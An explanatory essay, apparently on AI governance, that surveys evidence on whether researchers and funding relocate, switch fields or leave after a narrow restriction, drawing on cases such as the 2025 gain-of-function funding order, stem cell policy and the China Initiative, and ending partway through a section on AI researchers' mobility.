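# Where talent and capital go when one line of AI development is restricted

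## What can happen to people and money when one line of work is closed?

Governments, research funders and companies sometimes restrict one kind of research or development and leave related kinds alone. They withdraw grants from a class of experiments, outlaw a procedure, or cut off the equipment that the work needs. Most of the field's people and money remain, and how much the restriction achieves depends on where they go. Economists and scholars of science policy have followed such movements in stem cell research, climate policy and other fields. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many proposals for making it safer would stop some AI work while the rest carries on. The kinds of slowdown described in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) include a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from riskier projects to other ones, and a halt to some categories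 of work until developers can be confident of their safety. Moving people and money is the purpose of a shift in effort, but it is a side effect of a halt and can undo part of it.

Biology laboratories faced these choices on a small scale in 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order restricting federal money for "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. The order also ended such funding in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, as Axios reported in *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued a notice, *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025), that terminated support for some projects and suspended others with immediate effect. Press reports said more than 40 awards were suspended, and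 the Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 of them that were for tuberculosis research.

A tuberculosis team on that list can ask a foundation to fund the same experiments, move them to a laboratory in another country, or switch to a tuberculosis question the order doesn't cover. Its members can also leave research to work at a hospital or company, or leave without another job.

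Gain-of-function work is the restricted line here, meaning the work that a rule, ban, funding limit or supply cut targets. The order is a narrow restriction because the rest of tuberculosis research stays open. Displaced effort is the people, money and equipment that a restriction actually stops from working on the restricted line in its old place. It can relocate, be redirected or exit. Relocation means the same work resumes in another country, state or firm, or with another source of funds. Redirection means a move to a different line of work. Exit means leaving research and development, or standing idle. For example, an agency can give the grant to another applicant, and a microscope or a rack of chips can be used in the next project or sit unused.

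Headcounts are rare, but one exists for Joan Brugge's breast cancer laboratory at Harvard Medical School. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly all federal grants to Harvard researchers over the university's handling of antisemitism, including Brugge's seven-year, $7 million award. KFF Health News' *NIH Grant Disruptions Slow Down Breast Cancer Research* reports that the laboratory lost seven of its 18 employees. Four went back to school, one took a job at a health care management company, one left the country and one was still looking for work. Private donors later paid for two posts, which counts as relocation to a new source of funds. The management job and the unemployment count as exit. The students have left for now, though some may return to cancer research in a few years. The computational biologist who began a doctorate in Switzerland belongs under relocation or redirection,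 depending on what she studies there. None of the seven clearly took the same work elsewhere. Brugge stayed, but she now spends about half her time finding money, calming staff and following the news, so the project also lost a good deal of her effort.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) traces Russian scientists since the war in Ukraine began. Those who emigrated maintained their output in fields such as collider physics, and in some cases increased it. Their output fell in work that seems to have depended on particular patients, laboratories or equipment in Russia. Among those who stayed, output grew fastest on food security and domestic economic problems. A war closes far more than one line of work, so the size of these changes does not carry over to a narrow restriction. Still, the pattern suggests that work moves easily when its tools are available abroad.

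### Gross effect and net effect

The gross effect of a restriction is the effort it stops at first, such as through suspended grants and lost staff. The net effect is the reduction that remains after displaced people and money have moved elsewhere. Work that relocates is subtracted in full from the gross effect if it goes as well in the new place as it did in the old one. Nothing is subtracted for people and money that exit. Redirected work is subtracted in part, because some of it still advances the restricted line, and that share is called the spillback. For instance, an AI team barred from training the largest models might work on making training cheaper, and its methods would then help whoever next trains a large model.

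The net effect also depends on whether it is measured in one country or worldwide. A government that wants an activity out of its own country can treat relocation abroad as success. For a hazard that crosses borders, such as an escaped pathogen, only the worldwide risk matters, and relocation may leave that risk unchanged or move the work somewhere with weaker oversight.

Both measures need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the restriction. Civil servants have long experience with a similar problem, judging how many of the jobs or houses that follow a subsidy would have come anyway. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, warns that "business as usual" does not mean that nothing happens, because people and organisations go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. In an illustration from the UK government's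 *Additionality Guide*, employment in an area rises by 12,000, but 7,000 of those jobs would have come without the scheme. The guide counts changes in timing, place and quality as part of the effect, as well as changes in quantity. Restricted work may likewise disappear, shrink, move or happen later, and a delay can look like a disappearance if the effect is measured too early.

Postdocs and graduate students leave laboratories every year, so some of Brugge's seven might have left without the freeze. Emigration is also common, as the title of *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) indicates. Attributing every departure after a rule to that rule would therefore overstate both the gross effect and the relocation that follows it.

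### What a restriction acts on

A limit on public funding leaves the work legal, so the easiest response is to find another funder, such as a foundation, a company, a foreign partner or a state government. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* examines one such case, in which California put up $3 billion for stem cell research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, expect scientists to work around a funding condition most where the topic is "hot", other money is available and researchers disagree with the reason for the rule. Governments can limit these alternatives. As NIH director, Bhattacharya (2026) announced in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* a ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function work, together with bans on life sciences research involving certain countries or entities, which rule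 out some foreign partners.

A ban on the activity itself applies no matter who funds it, so private money no longer helps. People and money can then only move abroad or shift to related work that is still legal. People do not always move abroad, however. Grace points out that scientists in different countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, even though those countries have no explicit agreement against either, and that China imprisoned a man who had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies.

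Other rules restrict a product or its use. Scientists can keep studying a genetically modified crop that farmers may not plant, so little research has to move right away. The rule affects research more slowly, through investors who have lost the market that would have repaid them. Firms can launch the product in a country that allows it (relocation) or look for a permitted use of the same technology (redirection).

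Restricting an input works by making it scarce. For AI, the obvious input is compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train, test and run models, and Grace lists regulation of its production and trade among the ways to slow the field. A chip shortage affects every project that needs the chips, including those the restriction was not aimed at. It therefore also keeps some people and money from moving to other AI projects, leaving mainly work that needs little compute and relocation to places where the chips are still sold.

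Finally, a measure can target a named supplier, which stops one organisation and leaves its rivals free to continue. The Harvard freeze worked through grants, but it was this kind of measure because it targeted the university rather than the topic. Other universities could go on studying early breast tumours. In such cases, people and money can move most easily to a competitor. The losses fall on whatever cannot move quickly, which in Brugge's laboratory meant a trained team and the analysis of more than 100 tissue samples. Measures often combine several of these kinds. The 2025 order joined a funding limit to a list of countries. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and other organisations protested that the resulting stop-work orders went far beyond the intended scope and could drive researchers out of their fields.

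### Push and pull

Someone who leaves a field after a restriction may have been pushed out by the rule or pulled away by a better offer, such as higher pay or easier grants in a field that is opening up. Many cases involve both, and separating them takes good data.

In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the years around the China Initiative, a US Department of Justice programme against economic espionage and foreign influence. The programme made collaboration with China risky but did not forbid any topic. US scientists who had written several papers with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal funding a year after the tensions began than similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from other countries. They also moved further from their usual subjects, and slightly fewer of them were still publishing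 by the end of 2021 (92%, against 95% of the others).

Many scientists changed subject before they had won any new grant, which is evidence of the push. The evidence of the pull is that scientists who switched topics had no significant shortfall in federal funding compared with their counterparts in the other group, while those who stayed with their old subjects did. But scientists chose for themselves whether to switch, so those who switched may have been better able to win funding anyway. The pull was also missing in the most sensitive fields, including particle physics and nanotechnology, where changing topic was associated with larger losses of funding.

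The distinction between push and pull matters both for counting the people a restriction moves and for predicting where they go. People who would have left anyway for a better field are not part of the restriction's effect. People who are pushed out with no other field attracting them are more likely to leave altogether than to switch to another line of work. Climate economists have the same difficulty separating causes when they study "leakage", the relocation of emissions when one country taxes or caps carbon. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a review from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that investment shifts for many reasons unrelated to climate rules, such as growing demand in other regions. It also finds that models built before a policy usually predict more leakage than later studies measure. Part of that gap may come from the protection governments gave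 to exposed industries, so it doesn't show that relocation is always small.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a restriction, so researchers estimate it from a similar group that the restriction did not affect. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the restricted group from before the rule to after it and subtracts the change in the unrestricted group over the same period. The standard example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts, is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. They compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in neighboring Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed the same. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both states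 equally, such as the national economy. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule.

When one line of research is restricted, the comparison group is usually another field. Furman and colleagues say that the policy must not affect this field, that the two fields must have been similar beforehand, and that there must be reason to expect the restricted field would otherwise have followed the same path. They advise consulting scientists in both fields as well as comparing publication counts. The outcome must also measure the work itself, not just the words used to describe it. *Science under Threat* (2026) compares economists at universities with high and low federal funding after the US government turned against certain topics. The share of papers using terms about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points, an estimate on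 the edge of statistical significance. That drop could reflect a change in subjects or only in vocabulary.

Displaced effort makes it hard to meet the first of those conditions, that the policy leaves the comparison group unaffected. If ten researchers leave a restricted field and join the field that serves as its comparison, the gap between the two widens by twenty, and the estimated loss is twice the true one. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out this bias in general form. He attributes conflicting findings on US Empowerment Zones, which offered firms incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods, to the same problem. A study that compared the zones with distant districts found a clear fall in poverty, while one that used districts within 1,000 feet found no significant effect, possibly because the benefits had spread to those districts.

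Comparing groups can also understate an effect. Among scientists of Asian descent, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in topic-switching between those with Chinese co-authors and those without. Their explanation is that the second group felt the scrutiny as well. If so, the scrutiny had an effect that comparing the two groups doesn't show.

Butts proposes marking every unit close enough to be affected by the policy and estimating the counterfactual from the rest. That works where the effects stay local. Nobody has mapped the distances between research fields, though, so the analyst has to judge which fields are near. Using several comparison fields helps, since differences between their results can expose a problem. But *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) shows that such contrasts cannot reveal an error that all the comparison groups share, and displaced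 researchers who spread evenly over the neighbouring fields would produce that kind of error.

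## How easily do researchers change what they work on?

After a restriction, a researcher who stays in research and in the same place has to find another subject. The switching cost is the money, time or lost quality involved in getting a person or an asset working on something else. If it is low, a narrow restriction mostly redirects people, but if it is high, more of them will leave research or look for a place where they can continue the same work. Economists have measured this cost by estimating how much extra money persuades scientists to change subjects and by tracking how well their work goes afterwards. By both measures, it is high for science in general. AI looks different, since thousands of people took up language models within a year or two, although many of them had already been working on more closely related subjects than the numbers suggest.

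### The price of a small change of direction

Most applicants to the NIH choose their own topic and enter an open competition. The agency also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for subjects on which it wants more work, such as new technologies for studying the microbes of the human body. Scientists can see every request and choose whether to apply. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these choices to estimate how much funding it takes to get scientists to change subject.

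If scientists could change subject freely, they would move to whichever competition paid better, targeted or open. The extra applicants would lower everyone's chance of winning until the expected award (its size multiplied by the chance of getting it) was the same in both. A lasting gap therefore means that something keeps people out. First-year awards under the targeted calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year.

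To relate money to distance, Myers needed a measure of distance, and took one from the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers. The software scores two documents, a and b, by adding up a product over all topics:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(a) × w(b), where w(a) = λ(a) × √(1/f)

Here f is how often the topic occurs across all documents, and λ(a) depends on how many times document a uses it. Two papers score high if they both often mention the same rare virus, but gain little from both mentioning a common topic such as cells. Myers compared each scientist's earlier papers with the objectives of the call, or with the project they later proposed.

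Myers's online appendix gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. An average one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey form of HIV, and a distant one would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. These projects are about one standard deviation apart. All of them are in virology, yet the team would want roughly four times as much expected NIH funding to take the average project instead of the very similar one.

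Money also did little to change who applied. Of the roughly 20 million possible pairings of a scientist with a call in Myers's data, about one in 1,800 led to an application. Depending on the specification, a one-standard-deviation rise in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in the money on offer. Similarity has the strongest effect for scientists nearest the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

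Researchers find it hard to change topics partly because they may need new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Their knowledge and tastes also make it harder, because training shapes which ideas they notice and can judge. Funders do little to help with either problem. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant whose sole purpose was to let a laboratory change its focus.

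The fourfold figure may be somewhat off. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas with no active grants. If scientists avoid those areas for reasons other than distance, the figure overstates the effect of distance alone. Pressure from Congress could make it too low, because disease lobbies tend to press for topics that are also scientifically promising. Targeted grants helped winners publish in more highly regarded journals about as much as open grants did, and Myers thinks these applicants' productivity may more than offset the extra cost. But they volunteered, and most already worked close to the topic, so their results may not carry over to researchers whom a restriction forces out.

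The change of direction may not last, either. The American Council on Science and Health summarised an earlier draft of the study, in which many recipients returned to their old interests when the award ended. In that draft, Myers judged that lasting change would probably take much larger and sustained investment. This suggests that many researchers redirected by a temporary restriction will return to the old line once it reopens, at least if they have kept their skills and equipment.

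### What happens to the work of people who move

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the cost after the move, in 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million patents. For each paper they calculated a "pivot size", which is how far the author had moved from earlier work. They counted how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two sets of counts, a and b:

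pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited one journal 30 times and another 10 times. If the new paper cites the first journal 20 times and an entirely new one 20 times, the pivot size is 0.33. For patents, the measure uses the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

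Hill and colleagues then looked at "hits", the most cited 5% of papers in each field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents the figures were 8.0% and 3.8%. This "pivot penalty", the fall in impact as researchers move further from their earlier work, appeared across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and has grown over the past five decades. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to get published, so comparing published papers probably misses some failures.

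Most people in these data chose to move, so the averages are hard to interpret. A scientist may change subject because the old one was drying up or because recent projects had gone badly. The low hit rate would then reflect the scientist's situation as much as the distance moved. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that pushed people to change subject.

One kind of event was the retraction of a paper for fraud or serious error. Scientists who were building on the paper lost part of the basis for their next project, through no decision of their own. Hill and colleagues compared these scientists with similar ones whose sources had not been retracted, using a difference-in-differences design. The affected scientists moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their papers fell.

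Of all the evidence on switching, retractions come closest to a case where someone else closes a line of work, but they still differ from a restriction. A retraction reveals that the work was less promising than it looked, whereas a ban doesn't change its scientific promise, and a rival abroad may continue it. One bad paper also rarely closes a whole field, so most of these scientists could stay fairly close to their old subject, while a ban would probably force researchers to move further. Readers may also have come to distrust everyone who had relied on the retracted paper, which would lower those scientists' citations however far they moved.

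In 2020 scientists from many fields began studying Covid-19, and many of them moved unusually far from their earlier work to do so. Their Covid papers drew more citations than other work, as one would expect when so many people were reading about one subject. Among the Covid papers, though, impact still fell the further scientists had moved, so those who had started nearby kept an advantage.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of a draft praised the data but thought the work had underexplored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changing journal preferences could explain part of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure the distance of a pivot. Researchers who stick to one subject can also lose impact when their field goes through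 a paradigm shift, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

The larger limitation for judging a restriction is that citations measure impact, not effort. A biologist whose first paper in a new field attracts few readers may have worked as many hours on it as on any earlier one. So the pivot penalty doesn't show how many people a restriction moves or how much time they spend on the new subject. It does suggest that ten experienced researchers arriving from distant fields add less to their new field, at least at first, than ten who were already there. Work that receives few citations may still spill back to the restricted line.

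### Movement inside AI

Researchers did, however, move quickly into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) collected 16,979 papers on the subject posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. In 2023, 49.5% of first authors, who usually do most of the work, had not previously co-authored a paper in natural language processing (NLP), the field from which these models came. That was up from 41% a year earlier. Among last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, the share with no earlier NLP paper rose from 29% to almost 39%.

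Half of the field's first authors in 2023 were newcomers, but that share probably overstates how easily researchers switch fields. Of the 2,746 newcomers, 57% had at least one earlier paper in another field. The rest had no earlier papers in the data, and many of them were probably students starting out. That leaves roughly 28% of first authors who had previously published in another field.

Most of these newcomers came from nearby fields. About half of their earlier papers were in computer vision or machine learning, and software engineering, robotics and security were also more common among them than among authors with an NLP background. Many also kept working on their old subjects. Movva and colleagues found that newcomers tended to apply language models to problems in their own fields, such as image processing or the natural sciences, while experienced authors wrote more about how the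 models reason and how to evaluate or compress them. A roboticist who adds a language model to a robot is still working on robotics, whereas researchers affected by a restriction have to give up their old subject, which is harder.

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) examines movement in the other direction, out of NLP, by following 4,181 established NLP researchers. Until 2020, between 76% and 80% of their papers appeared at the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's traditional home. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine learning venues such as NeurIPS and ICLR had risen to 31%, from about 4% in 2015. New researchers also shifted away from ACL venues. Of those who published their first NLP paper as first author in 2019, 84% published most of their first three such papers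 at ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024.

Researchers can change conferences without changing subject, so Jurgens separated the two effects. When papers are sorted into broad subfields, 58% of the gain at general machine learning venues came from researchers sending the same kind of work to a different venue. The decline at ACL venues came mostly from a change in what people studied. How much researchers seem to change topic also depends on how finely the papers are sorted. With broad subfields, the median similarity between a researcher's earlier and later topics is about 0.95, both for those who moved away from ACL venues and for those who stayed. But about 74% of the papers fall into a single subfield called "Artificial Intelligence", so this measure misses nearly any move within AI. When Jurgens used 50 narrower clusters, the topics of those who had left changed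 noticeably more.

These figures exclude the 1,222 of 5,403 candidates (23%) who published no NLP paper after 2020. Jurgens describes them as having left research, but some may have switched entirely to another field, such as computer vision. The sample is therefore good evidence of where NLP researchers publish, but weak evidence of how many left the subject.

Jurgens also found that papers at general machine learning venues collected between 75% and 118% more citations than closely matched papers at ACL venues. The larger figure comes from comparing papers by the same author, so the gap is unlikely to be explained by more prominent researchers publishing at the general venues. Jurgens doesn't claim that the venue causes the extra citations. Still, the gap shows how much citations depend on audience, and it gives researchers a reason to move even when nobody is forcing them out. Like Covid-19,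 the growth of language model research drew people in with money and attention. Researchers whose line of work has just been closed may not find another field that offers them either.

### Are scientists moving further than they used to?

AI tools may be making it easier for researchers to change what they work on, by helping them read unfamiliar literature and write unfamiliar code. The best evidence so far is suggestive. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, traced the publications of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. The 2025 figure is 23% higher than the earlier trend would predict.

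Zheng and colleagues also computed a pivot size much like the one Hill and colleagues use, but based on the fields of cited papers rather than their journals. The average fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025, so scientists now move only slightly further than in 2011. The increase was small among junior researchers and largest among advanced ones, whose greater security and wider networks may let them take the risk of moving further.

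Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results show association, not cause. They couldn't observe who used AI, so they estimated AI use from writing style. Scientists with the strongest signs of AI-assisted writing did move between topics more, but they were already more exploratory before 2022, and the gap then widened. Changes in funding or in habits of remote collaboration after the pandemic could also have contributed. In contrast, a study of 41 million papers by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas, according to *Risky Business*, an article from the research foundation FQxI. Both findings could be true if individuals range more widely while AI-assisted work concentrates in well-known areas. But Zheng and colleagues also found papers spreading more evenly across topics, which is hard to reconcile with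 that explanation. It is too early to assume that AI has made switching easy for everyone.

### Short and long moves for AI researchers

None of these studies measured the distance between one line of AI development and another, so any ranking of moves is partly judgement. The shortest moves are probably between types of model. A researcher who moves from language models to image, video or speech models keeps most of the same programming tools, network designs and conferences. The large share of newcomers to language models who came from computer vision suggests that people readily move in the opposite direction. Moving from training a large model to making models cheaper to run, evaluating them or adapting them to a product also looks short. An AI team can use the same chips for another model, as long as it still has them, whereas a vaccine laboratory that changes subject may need new instruments.

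Moving out of AI development takes more retraining than moving within it. A machine learning engineer who wants to run experiments in cell biology has to learn laboratory methods, and one who turns to chip design needs years of knowledge about hardware. Policy work requires other skills. Collaboration reduces some of this retraining, because a biologist can do the laboratory work while the engineer builds the model, and AI agents that take over parts of the research may reduce it further. Even a move within AI may waste much of what some specialists know. An expert in running a single training job across tens of thousands of chips can easily switch to another type of model, but would have little use for that skill on small projects.

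How much a restriction redirects researchers therefore depends on what it covers. If a rule stops work on large language models but allows work on image models, most of the displaced researchers could switch to this related field and be productive again quickly, and spillback to language models would probably be high. A rule covering all large-scale training would leave them mainly with more distant fields or much smaller projects. Myers's results suggest that many researchers would then need substantial extra funding to switch to a distant field, and those who didn't get it would have more reason to leave research or look for a country that still allowed their old work.

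## Will researchers move to another place to keep doing restricted work?

Researchers who can't continue their work locally talk about moving much more often than they move, so it matters whether a figure comes from a survey of their plans or a count of those who have left.

### Plans and job offers among stem cell scientists

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. California voters approved a state stem cell programme in 2004, while states such as Michigan and South Dakota restricted research on embryos. Scientists who disliked their own state's rules could therefore look for work in another state.

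Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, sent a questionnaire to 1,033 US stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and received 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to biomedical researchers in less contentious fields and received 1,029 usable replies. Among principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, 34% of the stem cell group thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years to work in their field elsewhere, compared with 21% of the other group.

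That gap could exist simply because stem cell research is a fashionable young field in which universities compete for staff. Levine therefore estimated how the answers varied with both field and state. This allowed for anything that made a restrictive state less attractive to all biomedical researchers, such as low salaries, and anything that made stem cell scientists more likely to leave wherever they lived. On a ten-point scale of how likely they were to leave, stem cell scientists in restrictive states still scored 1.1 points higher than those factors would predict. The method resembles difference-in-differences, but Levine compared states at a single time and had no answers from before the rules.

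When asked for the single most important factor in a move, 37% of principal investigators chose the strength of the new institution's network of collaborators, and 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Yet when Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey to imagine that the state had approved $380 million for buildings and research, their average interest in working there rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten. Expressing interest on a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to moving, which may explain some of that jump. Scientists may also have assumed that a new institute would bring good colleagues with it. If colleagues matter that much, a state with only a few leading scientists is vulnerable, because each departure gives the others less reason to stay.

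A job offer is firmer evidence than a plan because an employer has to commit to it. In Levine's companion paper, excerpted by California Stem Cell Report (2006), offers to stem cell scientists came disproportionately from countries and states with permissive policies. These scientists were 1.6 times as likely as other medical researchers to have had an offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to Capitol Weekly. But scientists can turn offers down, and a popular field attracts offers whether or not anyone restricts it.

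Ties to a place also influence where people would consider going. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that permissive national policy helped predict which countries these scientists preferred. But across biomedical fields, China appealed mainly to the Chinese diaspora, while Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists.

Some stem cell researchers did leave the United States. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, moved from San Francisco to the United Kingdom in 2001, though he had decided to go before Bush announced limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Addresses on later papers suggest that the overall response was modest. Moves abroad by human embryonic stem cell researchers rose briefly in 2003, by an amount that could be due to chance, and moves to California rose for a short time after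 the state voted to fund stem cell research.

### How often scientists and inventors move

Patents list where their inventors live, so they can be used to count moves on a larger scale. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used US patents from 1976 to 2010 to follow "star" scientists, the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. In 2006, 6.5% of them moved to another state, compared with 1.7% of all US adults.

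Moretti and Wilson then estimated that when after-tax income in one state rises by 1% relative to another, the flow of star scientists from the second state to the first eventually grows by 1.8%. These flows are small. The busiest route, from Texas to California, carried about 26 star scientists a year, so a 1.8% increase would add roughly one person every two years. Across all routes, Moretti and Wilson estimated that New York gained about three star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, which would increase the state's total by 2.6% over ten years.

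Academic scientists did not respond to personal taxes. Moretti and Wilson suggest that colleagues and prestige matter more to them, which is consistent with the weight Levine's respondents gave to collaborators.

Moving to another country is rarer. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) followed inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000, focusing on "superstars", the top 1% by patents and patent citations. To separate the effect of taxes from other national changes, they compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate.

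Suppose a country lowers its top tax rate from 50% to 49.5%, so that top earners keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Akcigit and colleagues' estimates imply that the number of foreign superstar inventors working there would rise by about 1%, and the number of home-grown ones by only about 0.03%. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, a graphic based on the same research, only 4.6% of superstars and 0.6% of typical inventors move internationally.

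Estimates of how migration responds to taxes can't be used to predict how many people a ban would move, because a tax only lowers researchers' income, while a ban stops their work. Someone who wouldn't move for lower taxes might emigrate to continue a research programme. The estimates are more useful for judging who would go. Foreigners respond far more to tax differences than natives do. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors who had worked for multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of these differences, and that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their company did much of its research there. A restriction would therefore probably move foreign staff first, especially those whose employer already has a laboratory in a country that allows the work.

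### Departures around the China Initiative

The China Initiative of 2018 put pressure on scientists, many of whom could work in another country. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) searched the affiliations on more than 200 million papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after the Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% to 67%.

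In a survey for the same study, 61% of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent had considered leaving the country, but a far smaller share of such scientists left. Students from China earned about 5,800 US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020 alone, and most such graduates stay, so the 2,621 who left must be a small share of the group.

The Initiative also can't explain the entire increase. Physics World reports that more than 4,500 Chinese researchers returned from the United States in 2017, before the Initiative had started, roughly double the number in 2010. That count covers people who first published in China, while Xie and colleagues counted people who first published in the United States, so the two totals aren't comparable. Both were rising, though, as China spent more on science and offered returning scientists better posts. Comparing counts from before and after the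 Initiative began can't separate the effect of those incentives from the effect of the investigations.

Li and colleagues had a comparison group, but they counted scientists who had stopped publishing altogether, so their count would miss a physicist who moved to Beijing and kept writing papers.

Research that moves to another country can go better or worse there, depending on the field. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a study of elite journals that counted 31 scientists returning to China from all countries in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Returning chemists went on to outperform similarly qualified chemists who stayed in the United States, while returning life scientists fell behind their counterparts. Returnees also helped local researchers who began working with them, raising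 a citation-based measure of those researchers' quality by about 8% in the first year and 15% three years later. In chemistry, then, relocation may strengthen research as well as preserve it.

A country that loses researchers keeps using what they produce. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* traced patents that cite papers by scientists with US doctorates who later emigrated. US patent owners made about 70% of the citations to papers these scientists wrote before leaving and about 50% of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The share made by owners in the new country rose from 2% to 10%. If a government drives a line of research abroad, its own companies may therefore still apply the results.

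### After the US cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut research funding across many fields and tightened immigration rules. Three-quarters of about 1,600 scientists who answered a *Nature* poll in March 2025 were considering leaving the country in response, Eos reported. People thinking of leaving had more reason to answer, so the true share was probably lower. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs for *Before the Exodus?* (2026). The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than six months earlier.

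US-based scientists sent 32% more job applications to employers abroad in the first three months of 2025, according to the Association of American Universities' *Scientific Talent in America* (2026).

The clearest count of actual moves so far covers new physics PhDs. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports the results of an American Institute of Physics survey that asks each year's graduates where they are living the following winter. Among graduates who were not US citizens, the share living abroad rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year increase in three decades of records. Among US citizens, it rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. Established scientists probably moved at a lower rate, because new graduates have to find a job anyway and have no laboratory to leave behind. The institute didn't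 ask graduates why they had left, so its data can't separate the effect of funding cuts from that of visa rules.

In a STAT survey, 13% of NIH-funded researchers said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of funding changes (Ostertag, 2026, *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers*). The figure doesn't show how many people each laboratory lost. CNN identified at least 85 US-based scientists who had joined Chinese institutions full-time since the start of 2024 (Times Higher Education, 2025, *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China*). That is a minimum, because it includes only moves that reporters could find.

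Genetic Literacy Project's *Trump science funding cuts sending scientists abroad* (2026) reports that an estimated 95,000 employees left federal science agencies between September 2024 and December 2025. Most of them may have stayed in the country, and even in research, and nobody has a precise count of the scientists who have emigrated.

France's national research centre, the CNRS, launched a recruitment programme in April 2025 that offers foreign scientists stable posts and generous funding. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* describes one recruit, a physicist named Long, who now studies the W boson, a subatomic particle, from Lyon and Geneva. This kind of work is unusually easy to move because particle physicists share their largest machines across borders.

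### How often AI researchers change country

Established AI researchers seem to stay where they are even under political pressure. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted at the selective NeurIPS conference in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

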